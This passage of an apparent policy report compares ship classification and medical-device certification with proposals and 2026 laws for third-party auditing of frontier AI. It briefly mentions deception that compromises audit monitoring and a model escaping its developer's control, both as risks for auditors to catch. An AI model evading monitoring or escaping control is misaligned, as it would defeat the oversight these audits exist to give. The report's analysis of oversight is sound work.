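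The ship had also been part of the Alternate Compliance Program since 2006, in which six classification societies inspect American ships on the Coast Guard's behalf. The investigators criticised both the Coast Guard and the ABS surveyors. WorkBoat reported that the inspections had missed faults, including corrosion, that contributed to the sinking. MarineLink described the programme as a contributing factor but not the direct cause of the loss.

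The *El Faro* alone is limited evidence about ABS, because a better survey might not have saved a ship that sailed into a hurricane. The condition of other ships in the programme is better evidence. After the sinking, a team of experienced Coast Guard inspectors examined a number of them and found that several had been operating in poor condition for a long time. The head of the Coast Guard concluded that ABS had repeatedly failed to find or resolve longstanding defects. This was a serious problem for the whole American fleet, because ABS classed 92% of its large ocean-going ships. The investigators called for "seminal change" in how the Coast Guard ran the programme, according to The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy*.

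The U.S. Coast Guard was almost as critical of itself. It admitted that it had failed to supervise ABS adequately in this case and "has not sustained the proficiency and policy framework" to supervise certifiers in general. Its instructions included a supplement for each society, listing the American requirements that the society's own rules did not cover. The one for the *El Faro* was four years out of date, and some supplements existed in several versions. The Coast Guard acknowledged that the supplements had created more confusion than clarity.

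Delegation can cause this loss of skill unintentionally, because government inspectors who survey fewer ships get less practice and have less experience to pass on to recruits. This matters most for unusual ships. The *El Faro* ran on steam, which had become rare, and after it sank the Coast Guard had to create a course to teach its inspectors about steam plants.

A state that has lost these skills cannot easily take the work back. The head of the Coast Guard wrote that relying on outside certifiers had gone from "an option to a necessity". After another American ship, the *Marine Electric*, sank in 1983, investigators criticised the poor quality of its surveys, but the head of the Coast Guard at the time refused to condemn delegation as a whole. His successor took the same view in 2017, while admitting that the Coast Guard now depended on certifiers far more. That view may be right, but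 an agency that can no longer do the work itself has little choice but to hold it.

The Coast Guard therefore tried to improve supervision instead of ending delegation.

| What the investigators recommended | How the head of the Coast Guard responded |
|---|---|
| Attend more of the societies' audits of safety management | Agreed, but said that data on risk should decide which ones |
| Have local Coast Guard officers approve the assessment of each surveyor | Agreed in part: the societies would stay responsible for training, but the Coast Guard would check it and could bar individual surveyors from its work |
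| Abolish the societies' separate supplements | Agreed in part: a single supplement would replace them |
| Train inspectors in steam plants and in supervising certifiers | Agreed, and offered spare places to the societies' surveyors |
| Create a specialist centre to supervise certifiers | Agreed to consider this and other options |

Training courses can restore some knowledge, but they cannot replace years of practice. To get that practice, Coast Guard inspectors need to keep surveying some ships themselves, including ships that a classification society has already passed.

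European supervisors have a similar problem on a smaller scale. The MDR requires each designating authority to have enough competent staff permanently available, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Notified bodies*. But roughly 50 notified bodies are spread across about 20 countries, so a typical authority supervises only two or three and rarely handles a new application. The early joint assessments exposed weaknesses in some authorities as well as in the bodies they supervised, and at least one government quickly strengthened its designating authority in response.

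Joint teams let officials from a country with one notified body learn from colleagues who have assessed many. But after designation, each national authority monitors its bodies without direct central oversight, and the European Commission found that the authorities' procedures and results still vary. The proposal to bring outside experts into regular monitoring addresses this weakness. It would also make supervision of notified bodies stricter while other parts of the reform would reduce the number of checks those bodies carry out.

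## How governments check the certifiers

Designating authorities and flag states supervise certifiers mostly by examining their offices, staff and files. Governments can also examine what the certifiers have certified, as they do for ships through port state control. Port state control officers board foreign ships in their own country's ports and can detain a ship even if a classification society passed it the week before. These officers work for the government, and neither the shipowner nor the society chooses them.

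### A second look in port

In European ports, the officers work under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, or Paris MoU. Its members are 28 maritime authorities, including Canada's, though Russia's has been suspended since 2022. The agreement dates from 1982, after accidents such as the wreck of the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* had exposed how poorly some governments enforced the rules (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, *Port state control inspections in the European Union*, 2017). Eight other regional agreements now follow the same model.

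An officer starts with the ship's certificates and general condition, and inspects in more detail if there are clear grounds for suspicion. According to the Paris MoU's annual report, *Port State Control*, officers carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found at least one deficiency in 9,879 of them. They detained ships 688 times, or in 4.18% of inspections. That rate has risen for two years and is well above its pre-pandemic level. The Paris MoU could not find any one type of defect that explained the increase.

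Most detentions do not count against a certifier, because the crew may have neglected the lifeboats since the last survey or the ship may have hit a quay. Officers held a certifier responsible in roughly 100 of the 688 cases. The Paris MoU adds up these cases over three years and publishes the totals for each certifier.

| Certifier, 2023–2025 | Inspections | Detentions blamed on it | Rate | Rating |
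|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | High |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK) | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% | High |
| Croatian Register of Shipping | 220 | 1 | 0.45% | Medium |
| Phoenix Register of Shipping | 700 | 8 | 1.1% | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | Low |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% | Low |
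| "Other" (bodies without their own entry) | 342 | 35 | 10.2% | Low |

Counting "Other" as one certifier, 11 certifiers have a high rating, 18 a medium rating and 3 a low rating. Hellas Naval Bureau is one of the two bodies that Recorded Future judged likely to be fraudulent, so the ratings picked out at least one certifier that investigators distrusted for other reasons. The worst figures belong to "Other", a category that does not name the bodies in it.

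### How the rating works

A small society could have a bad three years by chance. Paris MoU therefore gives a low rating only if the number of detentions exceeds this limit:

N·p + 0.5 + 1.645·√(N·p·(1 − p))

N is the number of inspections, and p is the detention rate that the Paris MoU tolerates, 2% for certifiers. The first term is the expected number of detentions at that rate. The last term allows for chance, and the factor 1.645 corresponds to 95% certainty.

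For the Bulgarian Register, N is 273. The expected number of detentions is 273 × 0.02 = 5.46. The square root of 5.46 × 0.98 is about 2.31, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives 3.81. The limit is therefore 5.46 + 0.5 + 3.81 = 9.77, which Paris MoU rounds to 10. The Bulgarian Register had 11 detentions, so its rating is low. If its true detention rate were exactly 2%, it would have 11 or more detentions in 273 inspections only about 2% of the time.

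A matching formula, with minus signs in place of the two plus signs, sets the limit for a high rating. This is why the Croatian Register has a medium rating and NKK a high one, although their detention rates are almost equal. The Croatian Register had 220 inspections, for which the limit rounds down to zero, so a single detention kept it from a high rating. The Indian Register of Shipping complained in its *Circular no 23* that even a society with no detentions might miss a high rating if its ships had too few inspections, a number it could not control. In the latest results, however, two bodies with few inspections and no detentions have a high rating.

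The system is much more lenient toward large societies. The detention rate across all certifiers in the Paris MoU's table is about 0.4%, so the tolerated rate of 2% is five times the average. DNV could have had more than 300 detentions instead of 26 and still kept its high rating. The ratings can therefore identify very poor certifiers but do little to distinguish between the leading ones.

### From a rating to an inspection

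The rating affects how often officers inspect a society's ships. The Paris MoU sorts ships into three risk profiles, and Graziano and colleagues give the inspection intervals for each.

| Risk profile | Officers may inspect again after | Officers must inspect again after |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5 months | 6 months |
| Standard | 10 months | 12 months |
| Low | 24 months | 36 months |

A ship with at least five risk points is high-risk. A 20-year-old bulk carrier registered in Togo, for example, gets two points for its type, one for being over 12 years old and one for its flag, which is on the Paris MoU's black list at "medium risk". If its classification society has a low rating, the ship gets a fifth point and becomes due for inspection twice as often.

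To count as low-risk, a ship must use a classification society with both a high rating and EU recognition, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*. The shipping company, the flag and the ship's own record must also be good. A ship that meets all the other conditions but uses a society with a medium rating will face inspections about every year instead of every two or three years.

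This gives owners of good ships a solid reason to avoid mediocre societies. It influences the owner of the bulk carrier less, because that ship cannot become low-risk whichever society classes it. That owner gains nothing by moving from a medium-rated society to a high-rated one. For a ship with fewer points, even a low-rated society may not change the risk profile.

### What the ratings miss

An officer who finds a serious defect has to decide whether the society should have found it first. Paris MoU's *Criteria for Responsibility Assessment of Recognised Organisations (ROs)* allows officers to hold a society responsible only if it carried out the last survey for the certificate in question. Officers then attribute serious corrosion, cracks and other structural damage to the society unless the damage clearly arose after that survey. They generally attribute defects in equipment, such as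 fire mains and cargo hatches, to the society only if the survey took place less than 90 days earlier or the defect clearly existed during the survey. The society is not responsible for accidental damage or for equipment that someone has probably stolen.

These tests are sensible, but they require an officer to reconstruct what a surveyor could have seen months before. Officers differ even on the simpler question of whether to detain a ship. Graziano and colleagues analysed 32,206 inspections in 25 European countries in 2014 and 2015. Detention rates ranged from zero in two countries to 11.8% in another. After the researchers adjusted for the type of inspection and the ship's type, age and flag, one country's rate was still 6.1 percentage points higher than the reference country's, and another's was 4.8 points lower.

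After the same adjustments, an inspection by three or more officers was also 14 percentage points more likely to end in detention than an inspection by one. Larger teams may find more defects, but authorities may also send more officers to ships they expect to be in bad condition.

Cariou and colleagues' earlier study of the Indian Ocean was more reassuring. They attributed differences between countries' detention rates mainly to which ships called at their ports, not to how officers inspected them. Both findings may be right for their regions. In Europe, uneven strictness probably matters little for DNV, whose ships call at ports everywhere, but it could distort the rating of a small society whose ships mostly visit one strict country.

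The published rates also make no allowance for the age of a society's fleet. In Graziano and colleagues' data, the detention rate was 0.9% for ships less than five years old and 8.5% for ships over 30. Owners of old ships in poor condition are more likely to change class, so weak societies may end up with ships that would do badly under any surveyor. But age is unlikely to explain all of the difference between societies, because the Bulgarian Register's rate is about 28 times DNV's, while the rate for the oldest ships is only about nine times the rate for the newest. This comparison is rough because the age figures cover all detentions. A society can also refuse ships that it considers too worn, so its fleet partly reflects its own standards.

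Detentions are also a poor guide to disasters. Officers mostly find common, visible faults, such as defective fire doors, while hulls break in storms too rarely to show up in a three-year total. ABS has the best record in the current ratings, yet it classed the *Prestige*, and the U.S. Coast Guard strongly criticised its surveys of American ships after the *El Faro* sank. Both assessments could be right, since ABS may have improved since then and few American ships call at European ports. But a society can have an excellent detention record and still do bad work on part of its fleet.

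Officers may also be inspecting some of the wrong ships. The researcher Sabine Knapp and a colleague compared 790,000 inspections with 50,000 incidents. Knapp told TradeWinds that the best predictors of serious incidents included a ship's size, its age and how long its owner had been in business. Flags were "not an important factor", although they count for up to two points in the risk profile.

The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships operating outside legitimate oversight may pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port. Inspectors then have no opportunity to board them, so whoever certified them avoids a bad rating.

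### The new method from 2027

From 6 July 2027, the Paris MoU will no longer ask officers to decide who is to blame for a defect serious enough to detain a ship. According to its *Information on new RO performance calculation*, the defect will count against whichever certifier issued or endorsed the relevant certificate. If the hull is corroded, for example, the officer will select the certificate that covers the hull, with guidance from the database. Several such defects in one detention will count only once against the same certifier.

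The ratings will also depend on the average rate for all certifiers instead of a fixed 2%. Certifiers with a better rate than the average will be rated high, those with at least twice the average will be rated low, and the rest will be rated medium. Certifiers with few inspections will have separate criteria, so that one detention cannot put them straight into the lowest category.

These categories would be much stricter if applied to the current counts. The average is about 0.41%, so the threshold for a low rating would be about 0.81%. NKK would drop from high to medium, and most of the 18 medium certifiers would drop to low. The actual results will differ, because the new method will count more detentions per certifier. Officers began linking defects to certificates in January 2026, and the first ratings will use only that year's data. Ratings will first cover three full years in July 2029.

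The change removes an inconsistent judgement, but it also removes a protection for societies. A fire pump that fails a week after a careful survey will count the same as one that had been broken for years. Such failures wouldn't affect the ratings if they raised every society's rate equally, but equipment fails more often on old and badly maintained ships, so the new method will penalise a society more for the clients it accepts. That may discourage societies from taking on neglected ships, but it will also penalise a society that accepts them and makes their owners carry out repairs.

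One weakness of using an average is that the ratings would stay the same if every society became more lenient at once, since the average would rise. Paris MoU will also list certifiers alphabetically within each category, to emphasise that the ratings exist only to help select ships for inspection. Insurers and charterers who now use the ranking to compare societies will have to calculate it themselves.

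### Whether inspections improve ships

The best-known estimate of what an inspection achieves comes from *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008), which used 4,080 records from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. In the 874 cases where an inspection could be compared with the same ship's next one, the number of deficiencies fell by 63%.

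Repairs are the obvious explanation for the fall in deficiencies, since owners have to correct what officers find. But part of the fall may be a statistical effect, because a ship with an unusually bad result tends to do better next time even without intervention. The study had no comparable group of ships that officers left alone, and it measured deficiencies, not accidents. *Econometric analysis on the effectiveness across port state control regimes* (2007) combined 183,819 inspections with accident records and could measure an effect of inspections only for very serious accidents.

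Neither study shows that the ratings make the societies themselves stricter. An owner can repair a ship after a detention while its society keeps surveying ships as before.

### Medical devices after sale

Notified bodies have no equivalent of the Paris MoU ratings. National authorities carry out market surveillance, but for implants they, like notified bodies, depend on reports of failures. Ren (2024) notes that manufacturers must continuously monitor their devices after putting them on the market, and considers this monitoring the weak point of the EU's old rules, as the scandals over PIP implants and metal-on-metal hips showed.

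A manufacturer that has to correct or recall a device sends its users a field safety notice, and the national authority may also issue an alert. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, describes a study by Heneghan and colleagues in which manufacturers' notices in Britain rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the British authority's alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Manufacturers probably became more willing to report problems, since devices are unlikely to have become twelve times more dangerous in four years. A notified body whose clients issue many notices might therefore simply have more honest clients.

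Heneghan and colleagues also asked the manufacturers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details, including which body had approved each device. Only four manufacturers provided them. Without the approving body's name, nobody outside the authorities can tell who certified a faulty device.

Even with the names, a fair comparison would require knowing how many patients have each device. Port state control records inspections of good ships as well as bad ones, whereas incident reports cover only failures. If 10,000 hip implants certified by one notified body led to 20 reports, and 1,000 certified by another led to 10, the first body would have more reports but a lower failure rate, 0.2% compared with 1%. The comparison would also have to allow for the kind of device, since heart valves are riskier than dental fillings.

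Outsiders cannot easily judge the certifiers' reasoning either. In *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) wanted to compare the evidence behind European and American approvals. They had to use Austrian hospital-funding assessments instead, because no information was available on the clinical data that notified bodies had used. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which a notified body declined to share such data. The email described the body as "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer", which is at odds with its role as an independent certifier.

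### EUDAMED and registries

The EU is building a database, EUDAMED, that should fill some of these gaps. *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/2371* declared four of its parts ready in November 2025, and their use became compulsory on 28 May 2026. They cover companies, devices, notified bodies and their certificates, and market surveillance. The market surveillance part is for authorities only, according to *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025), from the Austrian regulator BASG. Notified bodies have until 27 May 2027 to finish entering their older certificates.

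The part for incident reports was not among the four. According to BSI, a notified body, the Commission expected it to be ready in the third quarter of 2026. Until the Commission declares it functional, incident reports go through national systems. In August 2026, RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reported that the notified bodies' trade group had asked for access to EUDAMED so that notified bodies could concentrate their checks on the riskiest devices, as the proposed reform of the MDR would require.

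Once both parts work, authorities will be able to link incidents to certificates and so to notified bodies, but they will still need to know how many patients have each device. Registries can provide these figures for some implants. A joint registry, for example, records each hip that surgeons implant and whether the patient later needs another operation, so it can show each model's failure rate. Europe and the United States increasingly rely on registries, according to *From Registry to Reality*, a 2025 commentary, but only a small minority of devices have data on how patients fare. Authorities could therefore use registries to build a table of notified bodies for hips long before they could do so for most other products.

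### Devices approved first in Europe

Researchers cannot compare notified bodies with one another, but they have compared the European system with the American one, in which a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether to approve a device. In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010. They searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

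| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| Devices with a safety alert or recall | 62 | 11 |
| Share | 27% | 14% |

Hwang and colleagues estimated that devices approved first in the EU had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls, after adjusting for device type, approval route, company size and other differences. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 6.2, so the true difference could be modest or very large.

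The simple percentages may mislead because 103 of the 232 devices had EU approval only, and some of those may have been too weak for their makers to try the American market. The statistical model treated this group separately but could not fully adjust for how experimental each device was, and a manufacturer with a risky new idea had good reason to start in Europe. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reported that American approval came a median of three years later for devices that needed the FDA's most demanding review. An alert may also concern a fault that harmed nobody.

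It is even harder to say how much of the difference is due to private certification, because the two systems also differed in what manufacturers had to prove. A public agency applying Europe's old rules might have approved many of the same devices. Public review is also not always demanding. Of the devices in the study that also had American approval, 40% were approved through a route that requires a manufacturer to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

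The industry's evidence that Europe was no less safe is weaker. The systematic review found only one earlier report that directly compared recalls in the two systems from 2005 to 2009. A consulting firm wrote it with money from AdvaMed, the American device industry's association, and the report was not peer reviewed.

A better argument in Europe's defence is that its doctors made little use of new devices until clinical trial results appeared. Hwang described this finding, from research by Matthew Grennan and colleagues, to TCTMD. If so, early approval would have exposed fewer patients to danger than the number of faulty devices suggests, though it would also have brought less benefit. This protection depended on manufacturers publishing their trials, and Hwang and colleagues found published results of the main trials for only 37 of the 75 most innovative devices.

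## Laws and proposals for private certification of AI

Plans for certifying AI take their basic arrangement from the certification of ships and medical devices, in which a government authorises private bodies to examine companies or their products. The plans differ on whether developers must take part, what the certifier should examine and what a developer gains by passing.

### Regulatory markets and private governance

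*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is an influential proposal for private regulation of AI. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Each regulator would develop its own detailed rules and methods, and could lose its licence if its clients missed the government's targets.

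Competition is supposed to make these regulators inventive, because companies will prefer one that reaches the required level of safety at a lower cost. This works only if the government can measure safety. If the target concerns common events, such as minor collisions between driverless cars, officials can soon tell an efficient regulator from a lax one. This is much harder when the target concerns rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator's clients together have a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 2% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record, and the lax one still has a 90% chance.

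Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. Developers that joined a licensed private body and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. This would give developers a strong reason to join, but people harmed by such misuse would lose the right to sue the developer.

The non-profit Fathom promotes a similar idea through a model law for US states that relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs). Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI changes too fast for a law to fix the right tests in advance. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that are accountable for real-world results. His argument for flexible methods is convincing, but it is still hard to judge a verifier by disasters that have not happened yet.

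### What an AI audit would involve

These proposals leave most of the practical work to the certifier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what that work would require. Outside experts with secure access to confidential information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, with auditors at higher levels seeing more and taking less on trust.

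| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test queries to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Several months | Some of the model's inner workings, training records and incident reports; interviews across the company | Undisclosed training of other models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
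| 3: high | Several years | Every model in full, the training data, and any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of facilities | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now, but thought that with heavy investment level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. At levels 1 and 2, an auditor has to assume that the company is not actively deceiving it. That is a significant weakness, because PIP practised this kind of deception when it hid its silicone.

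Much of the paper explains why an auditor should examine the whole company instead of a single model. A developer usually has many models, so an auditor might find the public chatbot safe while staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. A developer might also protect its public service well but store the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, on a poorly secured server. A thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor had approved.

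An AI system can also change much faster than a ship, because the developer can connect it to new tools or loosen a filter in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, examine major releases as they happen, and use software to monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously.

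To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. Another body would audit the auditors, as a public board in the United States does for financial auditors. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, so they have an interest in more auditing, but the paper states openly what each level would miss and how uncertain its cost estimates are.

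Access alone will not make auditors' conclusions reliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, points out in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that experts still find it notoriously difficult to design evaluations that measure what they are meant to. There is also little agreement about which risks matter most. An AI auditor may have to justify both the measurement and the limit it is compared with, while a ship surveyor can measure steel against a known limit.

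### The American measures compared

American lawmakers have adopted parts of these proposals. The main measures of 2026 differ, but all let the developer hire its own assessor, as shipowners and device manufacturers do.

| Measure | Must developers take part? | Who may assess them | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813, a law | No | IVOs that a state agency designates | A court may consider the audit, but the audit does not settle the case |
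| Illinois's SB 315, a law | Yes, from 2028, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | An independent third party | The state can fine developers that break the law |
| The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill | Yes, above certain levels of revenue and spending | An independent third party for compliance; a licensed IVO for the adequacy of safeguards | The government receives the reports and can revoke an IVO's licence |
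| The White House accord, a voluntary agreement | No | An independent external auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board receives the findings |

### California's voluntary scheme

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. A press release from the law's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO), according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

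An applicant will have to show its qualifications and describe the tests and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts and can reach conclusions without the developer controlling them. An IVO may charge the developer a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This prevents a developer from paying only for a favourable report. The IVO will still want to win the next contract, though, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

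The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that consider factors such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and relevant changes in its funding. But the law does not require anyone to repeat a sample of an IVO's tests, so the agency may learn more about how an IVO works than about whether its conclusions are right.

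Working groups will help identify standards, and must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety. The engineers will know things that officials do not. Including competitors may stop one company from writing the rules to suit itself, but it will not stop the companies from agreeing on an undemanding standard that suits them all.

The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO, and failing to follow one of the standards does not in itself make a developer liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of these standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital sued the developer, the developer could present a favourable audit as evidence of care. The hospital could reply that the auditor never tested the model's hacking abilities, or that the developer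 ignored the auditor's advice.

An earlier version of SB 813, from 2025, was closer to Ball's proposal and would have given certified developers a defence against such claims. The final law is better for victims, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer. Customers and insurers may partly make up for this if they start asking for audits, as they do for class certificates in shipping.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California must first join a state register. SB 813 defines covered audits as ones that assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Registration is separate from designation as an IVO, so a registered auditor has not necessarily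 shown the agency that it can assess the risks of a frontier model.

Lawmakers loosened AB 1405's independence rules before passing it. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars this only while the auditor is taking part in the audit, though it also forbids audits by anyone with a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. An auditor who hopes to join a well-paying AI company could therefore apply soon after signing its report. The MDR's three-year waiting period covers the opposite move, from manufacturers to notified bodies.

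Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI welcomed them but said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

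Other states have moved more cautiously. Connecticut chose a pilot. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) and recommend a law. The state's lawmakers could consider a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

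Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 2028, a developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire a third party to audit it every year.

The audit covers the developer's compliance with the part of the law on "frontier AI frameworks". A framework is the developer's own published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and governs their use inside the company. The auditor must report whether the developer complied and make recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). The law also regulates the auditor's access and the publication of results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

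The developer therefore writes many of the rules that the auditor applies. Suppose a framework allows the release of any model that scores below 50 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test properly and that the model scored 45, but a compliance audit need not cover whether 50 was a safe limit. Shipowners, by comparison, cannot set the corrosion limits for their own tankers.

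It is worth checking whether a developer keeps its own promises, because commercial pressure may tempt it to ignore them. An annual audit makes that harder to hide. The audit may also encourage developers to promise less so that they have less to comply with, although publishing a weak framework exposes it to criticism.

The fines are modest for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that must have an audit, and about what Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to cost. The fine alone might not persuade a developer to pay for a thorough audit, but few large companies would want the publicity that would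 come from refusing one.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the bill went to House committees on 23 July. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Like the Illinois law, it requires a compliance audit, but adds a separate assessment of whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate.

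| | Compliance audit | Assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Assessor | A competent, independent third party | An IVO with a federal licence |
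| Frequency | Once a year | Continuing work, with a report at least every six months |

The assessment is much closer to certification than the audit is. An IVO would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must arise in certain ways, such as through help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

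Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about this balance. One might expect great medical benefits from a model, while the other gives more weight to a small chance of an epidemic. As with ratings of complex securities, such disagreement gives the client a reason to shop for the more favorable IVO. The bill limits this by requiring the government to approve each IVO's methods before licensing it.

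A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding sources and explain how its methods would keep up with the technology. Expert panels could advise on whether to grant or revoke a licence.

Developers would have to give an IVO timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records. They could impose reasonable security measures, but the IVO would have to report any material limit on what it saw. The assessment would also cover models that a developer uses only internally. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not press for changes before officials saw it.

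The bill is unusually tough on IVOs because it would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had not carried out. This gives an IVO a good reason to document the problems it finds. But before revoking a licence, officials would have to establish that the protection had been inadequate, which could be as difficult as the original assessment if there had been no accident.

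Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. For a company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, a $5 million assessment would add about 0.15% to one year's average spending. A shortage of qualified assessors is a more likely problem. The duty to hire an IVO would therefore start no earlier than a year after the government had licensed the first one with capacity for the work. This avoids a fixed deadline like those the EU had to postpone for medical devices, but developers might still have little choice, since the first IVO might also be the only one.

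Fathom supports the bill because it sets one public standard and lets licensed verifiers compete on how to test for it. The bill's relationship to state laws could cause conflict. Two of its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, wrote an earlier draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which had a section on the "federalization" of state laws on developing AI models. If Congress adopted something similar, a federal system could replace state requirements such as the Illinois audit.

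### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement on what the president calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

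The accord does not specify who may carry out the external assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A developer could even hire the firm that helped design its safeguards to assess them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is sound. The IMO's rules for ships and the MDR both forbid certifiers from assessing what they have designed.

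### When the EU requires a notified body for AI

The European Union's AI Act requires notified bodies to assess some AI systems, but it does not require this for frontier models simply because they are powerful. Only "high-risk" systems need a conformity assessment under the Act, and Jacobs and colleagues show that who carries it out depends mainly on why the system counts as high-risk.

| AI system | Who assesses it |
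|---|---|
| A regulated product, or a safety component of one, that already needs third-party assessment | Usually the notified body for that product, which also checks the AI Act's requirements |
| A listed biometric system | The provider or a notified body if the provider fully applies the relevant standards or specifications; otherwise generally a notified body |
| A system for another listed use, such as education, employment or law enforcement | The provider itself |

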